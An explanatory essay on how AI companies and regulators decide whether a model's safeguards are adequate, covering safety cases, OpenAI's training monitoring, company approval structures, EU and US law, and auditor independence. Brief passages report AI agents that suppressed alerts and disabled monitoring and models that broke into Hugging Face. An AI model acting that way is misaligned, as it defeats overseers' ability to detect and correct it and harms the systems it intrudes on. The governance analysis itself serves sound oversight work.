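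Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections describe badly made safety cases. They say a good one collects evidence about risks throughout development, and safety work continues after release. As a more direct remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave, who also did not want to abolish safety cases, recommended shorter documents called "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

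The Nimrod case weakens the first reply. The aircraft's operators also had rules that called for a proper safety case, but the rules did not help because the people applying them expected to find nothing wrong. Barrett and colleagues' approach addresses that problem better, provided reviewers have enough time and access to look for defeaters.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from release to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", explaining that the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new abilities emerge as models improve.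 The company was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into formal practice.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. A case should cover how training discourages misaligned behavior, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the model during training. Another team member then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI should immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

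These guidelines answer part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, because the argument begins before the model is finished. The dissent report also makes someone responsible for finding defeaters, although that person is on the same team. OpenAI was still introducing the measures when it published them.

Monitoring was the most developed part. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI had made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds about 20% to the computing power required. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

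Soon afterward, in October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program, and two other safety employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI disputes their account. If they are right, the dissent reports under the guidelines may be less frank than intended.

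### What the public does not see

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports its committee receives and the committee's decisions and reasons. Employees can request a summary, with limits on highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI publishes an account of the tests, its reasons for the decision and, if the model is beyond the High threshold, information about its safeguards. It may summarize or redact the results to protect safety or intellectual property. Under its September guidelines, it should also publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents.

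Some secrecy is justified, since a full list of routes to severe harm and safeguard weaknesses would help attackers. But the details a company withholds may be the ones a reviewer needs. If Model M's developer published only that monitoring missed 40% of testers, outsiders could suspect that the safeguards shared a weakness, but to confirm it they would need the separate result for the 15 testers who had already defeated the refusals and filters.

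Barrett and colleagues recommend controlled disclosure. A developer would say publicly that further evidence exists and explain its role in the argument, then show it to trusted outside reviewers where possible. Those reviewers would need more access for more dangerous systems.

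## Who decides inside AI companies

When a reviewer finds a flaw in the decision file, the finding protects the public only if it changes what the company does. Whether it does depends on who recommends, who decides, and who can overrule the decision.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's staff compile reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then submit them to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. In 2026 it became unclear which staff do this work. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

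After reading the reports on safeguards, the group can reach one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends release.
- It needs more evidence, and asks for further tests of the safeguards.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends stronger ones or a more limited release.

Suppose the group learns that 20% of testers defeated all of Model M's safeguards, so releasing the model would add 0.8 in 1,000 to the yearly risk (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative). The group would probably choose the third finding and might suggest releasing the model only to vetted users. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk.

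The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The chief executive could therefore overrule the committee and release Model M, but would then be claiming to apply OpenAI's standard better than the committee that exists to apply it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for either body. If the board reversed the release of Model M after a month, it could withdraw the product but not the help users had already received. In October 2025, six months after the framework, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee authority to halt a release. For European purposes, the board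 of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks, according to the company's governance framework.

### Why the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster"

OpenAI's framework states that the Safety Advisory Group can't block a decision by prolonging the debate, because the chief executive can decide without its participation. The group has no veto, and it can't delay a release by asking for one more test or by failing to reach a conclusion.

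There is a reasonable case for such a clause. A committee that can delay a decision forever can in practice veto it, even if nobody intended that. And if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in Model M overnight, the chief executive should be able to shut the model down without calling a meeting.

But the clause is broader than these reasons require. OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent risks, and the clause applies to releasing a model as well as withdrawing one. A narrower rule would let the chief executive act alone to stop a model, but would require a release to wait until the group had made a finding or a deadline had passed.

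The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could cause severe harm, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It can also request laboratory studies and opinions from independent experts. These powers let it influence what the chief executive knows, and a written finding that the safeguards are insufficient would be awkward to ignore.

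Leadership has more control over the group than the group has over leadership. It appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. This is an obvious threat to the group's independence. The group makes recommendations on both releases and changes to the framework, but leadership decides. Leadership can therefore rewrite the standard it applies, subject to the board.

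### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required two people to agree, whereas OpenAI requires only one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw how the company carried out the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also committed to maintaining the officer's position.

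The board and the Trust learned of the decision in time to object, although it did not require their approval. Telling them before release is better than a review afterward, provided they have more than a few hours to read the file.

The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's original description of the Trust. Its rules were meant to keep its five trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic, and it would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust's main power was therefore to choose board members, not to decide on particular releases. A critic commenting on the post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check. The critic argued that the board of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, could already dismiss the chief executive in the public interest, even at great cost to shareholders.

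That criticism concerns what the law allows directors to do more than how they are likely to act, which depends partly on who chose them. The Trust has also gained more direct powers since then. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it regular briefings, the right to request outside review of a risk report, and the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. However, its main document is now a risk report that covers all of the company's deployed models rather than a single release. An outside review of that report may come too late to affect a particular model's release. The strongest check is still that the board and the Trust can each block decisions that rest heavily on a comparison with competitors.

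### Google DeepMind's councils and Microsoft's executives

Google gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go to general release only after an "appropriate" governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

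Google's arrangement is stronger on paper than OpenAI's, because a council can stop a release by withholding approval. But Google did not say which council had to approve which decision, how council members vote, or whether a senior executive could overrule them. The framework's third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced, extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This matters because a company can take on serious risk before it has a product to release.

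Microsoft's 2025 framework assigned the final decision to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance program, or their delegates. Staff had to send them a recommendation arguing that the safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. These executives may face less commercial pressure than a chief executive, but they also had to consider benefits and risks in the same decision.

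| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board, or its safety committee under the 2025 agreements | The safety committee, which can demand reports |
| Anthropic (2025 procedure) | Staff who prepare the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by refusing to approve | The board and the Trust, before release |
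| Google DeepMind (2025 procedure) | Staff who prepare the safety case | The "appropriate" governance body | That body, by refusing to approve | Governments, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

### Advice, veto and joint sign-off

Decision-makers can ignore an adviser. A reviewer with a veto can stop a release, but only by acting, so the release goes ahead if the reviewer is absent, undecided or afraid to object. Under joint sign-off, the release waits until each person has approved it.

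A second check helps less when it shares a weakness with the first, as with Model M's filters and monitoring. Suppose a chief executive would mistakenly approve 30 of every 100 models with inadequate safeguards, and a safety officer would mistakenly approve 20. Both would approve only 6 of the 100 if their mistakes are independent, but 20 if the officer misses only models that the chief executive also misses. Two people who read the same incomplete report, or who want to meet the same launch date, may add little to each other's judgment.

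Requiring two people to approve a release also blocks more models with adequate safeguards. If each person wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 such models, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 19. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful a mistaken release would be compared with a mistaken delay.

With advisory review, the number of inadequate models released lies between these results and the 30 released when the chief executive decides alone, depending on how often the chief executive follows the advice. Advice can work well under a cautious chief executive. It is weakest when the chief executive is determined to launch, which is also when the company most needs a check.

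OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let a single senior safety leader stop a training run, but its Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. This is odd, because a release exposes far more people to the model. One possible justification is that a pause in training is easier to reverse than a cancelled launch, but the wider exposure seems a better reason to have a veto at release.

### One accountable executive

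The best argument for a single decision-maker is that everyone knows who is accountable. On a committee, each member can assume that someone else has checked the weak points in the documentation. A chief executive also controls the money and staff needed to fix a problem, while a safety officer who rejects a model may not be able to pay for better monitoring. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for providing these resources.

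However, the chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety. Delaying a launch visibly loses money within weeks, while a release that adds 0.8 in 1,000 to the yearly risk will almost certainly be followed by a year without a severe event. The chief executive will then look right, whether or not the decision was reasonable. Holding someone accountable afterwards is a poor incentive when the harm is rare and too large for any one person to answer for.

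Leaders with commercial responsibility don't always choose to release. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, announced the November 2026 pause, as Eadicicco reported. But a rule also has to work under less cautious leaders. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks that once AI can automate research, developers should have controls that stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use the models.

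A company could keep one accountable executive and still limit that person's discretion. The chief executive could delay any model, but would need the board's approval to release one that the reviewers had found insufficiently protected. The company could still act quickly in an emergency, but board members would share responsibility for the riskiest decisions, which they may not want to do.

### Does a tie mean release or delay?

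Suppose half of Model M's reviewers believe its bypass share is 10%, which is within the limit, and half believe it is 20%, which is too high. Someone has to decide which side has the burden of proof. The company releases the model if critics must show that the safeguards are inadequate, but waits if the product team must show that they are adequate.

The right rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards are adequate, *L* the cost of releasing a model whose safeguards are inadequate, and *D* the cost of delaying one whose safeguards are adequate. Release is the better choice only if

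***p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*)**

If a mistaken release would be nine times as harmful as a mistaken delay, the company needs to be more than 90% confident that the safeguards are adequate before it releases the model. An even split would justify release only if a mistaken delay would be more harmful. That could be true, for example, if the model would save many lives and a delay would not improve its safeguards, but the people who want to release it should have to show this.

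At the first stage, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on showing safety by treating a model as over a capability threshold if it cannot rule this out. It did so with Astra in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold, Constantin reported. For a model at the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* also calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

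When the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, the burden of proof stays with the product team, because the group must be "confident" before it recommends release. If the group were evenly split over Model M, it could hardly claim to be confident, so it should ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. But OpenAI sets no level of confidence for the chief executive, who makes the decision and can choose to accept the risk even if the product team hasn't met that burden.

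Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, a standard that also favors delay in a tie, but its commitments for its own models are weaker. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it to, but that freedom doesn't settle what the company must do when its reviewers are divided.

A burden of proof can also be too heavy. No number of failed attacks can show that every attack will fail. If reviewers can keep asking for more evidence without saying what would be enough, they can block deployment indefinitely. They should therefore state in advance how confident they need to be and which result would change their minds.

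OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation during training, which would move the burden earlier. The quality of that documentation may become harder to judge as AI systems help produce it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, analysts hold the evidence to very high standards and consider whether AI systems have manipulated it.

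## What laws and outside authorities require

A company that releases a model despite its reviewers' doubts is accountable first under its own rules, and now also to regulators and courts. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have mostly let companies define acceptable risk themselves, but require them to write the definition down, follow it and report failures. A court judging the company after something goes wrong does not have to accept that definition.

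### The acceptance decision under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not state how much remaining risk is too much. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

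The Code's Safety and Security chapter breaks the decision into five steps:

1. **Risk tiers.** For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use another criterion.
2. **Acceptance rule.** The company explains how it gets from the tiers to a verdict on each risk and on the overall risk, and why that rule is sound.
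3. **Safety margin.** The margin must allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, for tests that understated the risk, and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off.
4. **Decision.** The company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, it must add suitable safeguards. It may also have to restrict or withdraw the model, and it must assess the risk again before going ahead.
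5. **Written justification.** In a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the company explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would make the justification lapse.

The third step accounts for the possibility that safeguards may be weaker in use than in testing, which companies' own examples of safety margins leave out. But the Code does not set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk. If Model M's developer signed the Code, it could keep its limit of 0.5 in 1,000 (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative). It would have to explain why a margin of 0.1 in 1,000 is enough, given that a bypass share of 12.5% instead of 10% would eliminate it. It could also state that its justification no longer holds if the bypass share exceeds 12.5%.

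The company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This can happen if one of the named conditions occurs, further training makes the model more capable, customers use it in riskier ways, or there is a serious incident. Suppose a new jailbreak raises Model M's bypass share to 15% two months after release. The added risk is then 0.6 in 1,000, and the company must reassess the model without waiting for a scheduled review.

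For its most capable models, a company must in any case consider an update every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The AI Office receives the full reports, while the public gets at most a summary.

The opening principles of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) come closest to setting an outside standard. Signatories recognize that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company would find it hard to defend filters much weaker than its rivals'. But the principle gives less protection if the best available safeguards are still inadequate.

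### What the AI Office can enforce

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that began that day. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, and order companies to take corrective measures or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models both before and after release.

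Companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 or later. The delay does not affect the rules for advanced general-purpose models.

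The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one argument about one danger. At that rate, 36 people doing nothing else could examine about 100 such arguments a year, or 25 models with four dangers each. That might be enough to read the reports, but it would leave no time for the unit's own tests.

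The AI Office also has to find out what is happening inside companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, Gao reported. If the AI Office thinks a company has set its limit too high, it has to show that the company's justification is poor, because the Code sets no numerical limit.

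### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

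The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, and it may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

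None of this sets a standard for how far safeguards must reduce risk. If Model M's developer published its limit of 0.5 in 1,000 and then knowingly released a model that added 0.8 in 1,000, it would break the law because it violated its own framework. A competitor that had published a limit of 5 in 1,000 could lawfully release the same model. If a developer had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" risk, a violation would be hard to prove, so the Act gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The Act partly offsets this incentive by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

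New York's legislature came closer to setting a standard when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with duties modeled on California's. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

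| | EU Code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main documents | Framework and Model Report for the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Public framework and transparency reports | Public framework and transparency reports |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
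| Who defines acceptable risk | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | The company | The company |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter such a company by itself, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

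The main federal instrument is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), supported both state laws but called for mandatory federal rules, including common testing requirements. Lehane also wanted a duty to notify an organization promptly when a model breaches the organization's security and accesses or damages its protected systems or data. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed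 limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules to control the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

### One company's translation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 28, 2026, is both the company's safety framework for California and the public summary of its EU framework. It applies to models OpenAI has released. It also covers models used only internally in some cases where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight.

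OpenAI sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers roughly what an attacker could find publicly, or some technical help with known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons and loss of control, although most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". It had set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by monitoring use after release.

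The tiers for cyberattacks soon became outdated, because OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. The Code calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the May framework has no tier above Tier 3. To assess Astra as the Code describes, OpenAI would need a fourth tier or some other criterion. The tiers also do not determine whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

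The framework is more precise about procedure. OpenAI will review the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. A regulator can check whether OpenAI met these deadlines much more easily than it can check whether OpenAI was right to call a risk acceptable.

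### How a court would judge adequacy afterward

In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred and taken more care to prevent it. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

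***B* < *P* × *L***

Identity checks on Model M would cost $5 million a year (*B*) and prevent two expected deaths, valued at $20 million (*P* × *L*), so leaving them out was negligent. The developer could not defend itself just by showing that it had stayed within its own limit of 0.5 in 1,000. The formula is less strict than the British rule of "gross disproportion" because it does not require a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

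A court is supposed to consider only what the company knew or should have known when it decided to deploy. That is difficult after a disaster, when a risk of 0.4 in 1,000 may look like an obvious danger. Courts also see only the releases that went wrong, and no award of damages could cover a loss of 10,000 lives.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of foreseeability before any catastrophe has occurred. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

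California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the state can prove that earlier incidents were similar, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that this one was unforeseeable.

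Boone describes the case mainly as one of public nuisance and deception, not ordinary negligence. In California, a public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights, and courts weigh the harm against the conduct's social value. The judge might therefore have to weigh the benefits of OpenAI's research against its dangers, as some companies do when they decide whether to release a model.

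Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Outsiders can use such disclosures to judge a company's safeguards, but plaintiffs can also use them to help prove that the company knew of the danger. Companies may respond by writing less down, although a company that hid a known weakness would be more vulnerable to a deception claim.

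OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

The first point may help OpenAI show that no better method was available, but a common practice can still be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not supply them. That was a negligence case, so it does not decide this one. The other improvements are more relevant to whether a court order is still needed than to whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate in July.

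### Shared limits

On November 30, two weeks after the suit, OpenAI proposed a standard for every leading lab. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

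OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to the word that comes next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed perplexity as a common measure eight days earlier and published the company's own figures.

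Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model skills such as writing code.

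There is some evidence for the first drawback. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by only about half. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led those companies to put more effort into other methods.

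Even a perfect measure of capability would tell a lab only when it had reached a limit, not which safeguards would allow it to continue. OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it does not specify how good the monitoring must be. Constantin notes that the proposal also does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to saying there are no limits. That would be true if each lab could certify its own safeguards, but an outside body with the power to refuse approval could make the limits binding.

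Even an outside body might lack a sound basis for its decisions. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a similar plan in which auditors could halt a company's development if its safety case did not convince them. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgments without a principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerous work with the auditors' endorsement.

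Westover also objects that blocking only dangerous deployments may come too late, because a company can create serious risks before it releases anything. OpenAI's proposal could avoid this problem if the limits applied during training, since a lab can measure perplexity long before release.

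## Keeping reviewers independent of product teams

Anyone who judges a safety case may face pressure to approve it, whether they sit on a company committee or work for an outside auditor. Companies often call their reviewers "independent", but how much pressure those reviewers could resist depends on how the review is set up.

### What an outsider can check

Nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, but an outsider can ask for six facts:

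- who appoints the reviewer
- who pays the reviewer, and whether the reviewer gains from a launch
- who can promote or remove the reviewer
- who decides what evidence the reviewer sees
- who decides how long the review may take
- who may publish the findings

An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose Model M's developer hires a retired professor who owns no shares in the company and whose contract nobody can end early. The developer shows the professor only a summary that leaves out the results revealing the shared weakness in Model M's filters and monitoring, and the professor approves the release. An employee with access to the full records would see the weakness but might have reasons to keep quiet.

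### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The people who build and run a product manage its risks, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board, so that executives cannot suppress the findings.

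In an AI company, the research and product teams are responsible for managing risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's safety councils mainly challenge how those teams do it, although some of these bodies have also had the power to stop a release. For Model M, the product team would report its test results, and a risk specialist would ask whether the filters and the monitoring share a weakness. An auditor would check whether the specialists ask that question about every model and what the company does with the answers.

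Of the three groups, the auditors are the hardest to find. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee important decisions, but their role is closer to that of the board, which the model places above all three. Without their own auditors, directors depend on the executives they supervise for information.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group does poorly on most of the six checks. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for a year at a time, chooses the chair and can act without waiting for the group's advice. The members are company leaders, so the executives who appoint them can also influence their pay and promotion, and any who own shares stand to gain from a successful launch. Other employees prepare the reports the group reads, and the company controls what the public sees.

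None of this shows that the members are timid. Senior people who know the product may notice problems that an outsider would miss, and they may have enough standing to argue with the chief executive. But if the group approves ten models in a row, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards were good or the chair approved the models to secure another term.

OpenAI could fix much of this without slowing its decisions. The board's safety committee could appoint the chair, give members longer terms and keep the power to remove them. Members could recuse themselves from judging safeguards their own teams built.

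### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The staff who prepare the evidence need protection too. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 and assigned its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly called this streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

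The two accounts conflict over whether the team still exists, but not over whether OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject. If all these leaders report to the head of safety, product managers do not control their careers, which matters more for independence than the team's name. The division could still leave gaps, because a specialist in biology might not notice that a model's hacking skills threaten the monitoring that the biological safeguards depend on. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to bypass the company's technical safeguards could compromise its ability to track every other risk.

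### What happened when auditors stopped depending on factories

The best evidence that such arrangements change what reviewers report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state regulator. About half of 473 plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a separate team repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

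Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the auditors' characters.

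Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

A factory's emissions are also much easier to remeasure than the remaining risk from an AI model. But a separate team could repeat some of the tests behind Model M's estimate, such as 10 of the 60 attacks on its safeguards (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative). The team would choose the tests at random after the developer had submitted its results. An auditor could also look for suspicious patterns. If the developer reported added risks of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.49 in 1,000 for three successive models, against a limit of 0.5, the auditor would have good reason to examine how the developer reached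 those figures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about reviewers who are employed by the company they review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf that an aircraft meets FAA rules. Boeing selected and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

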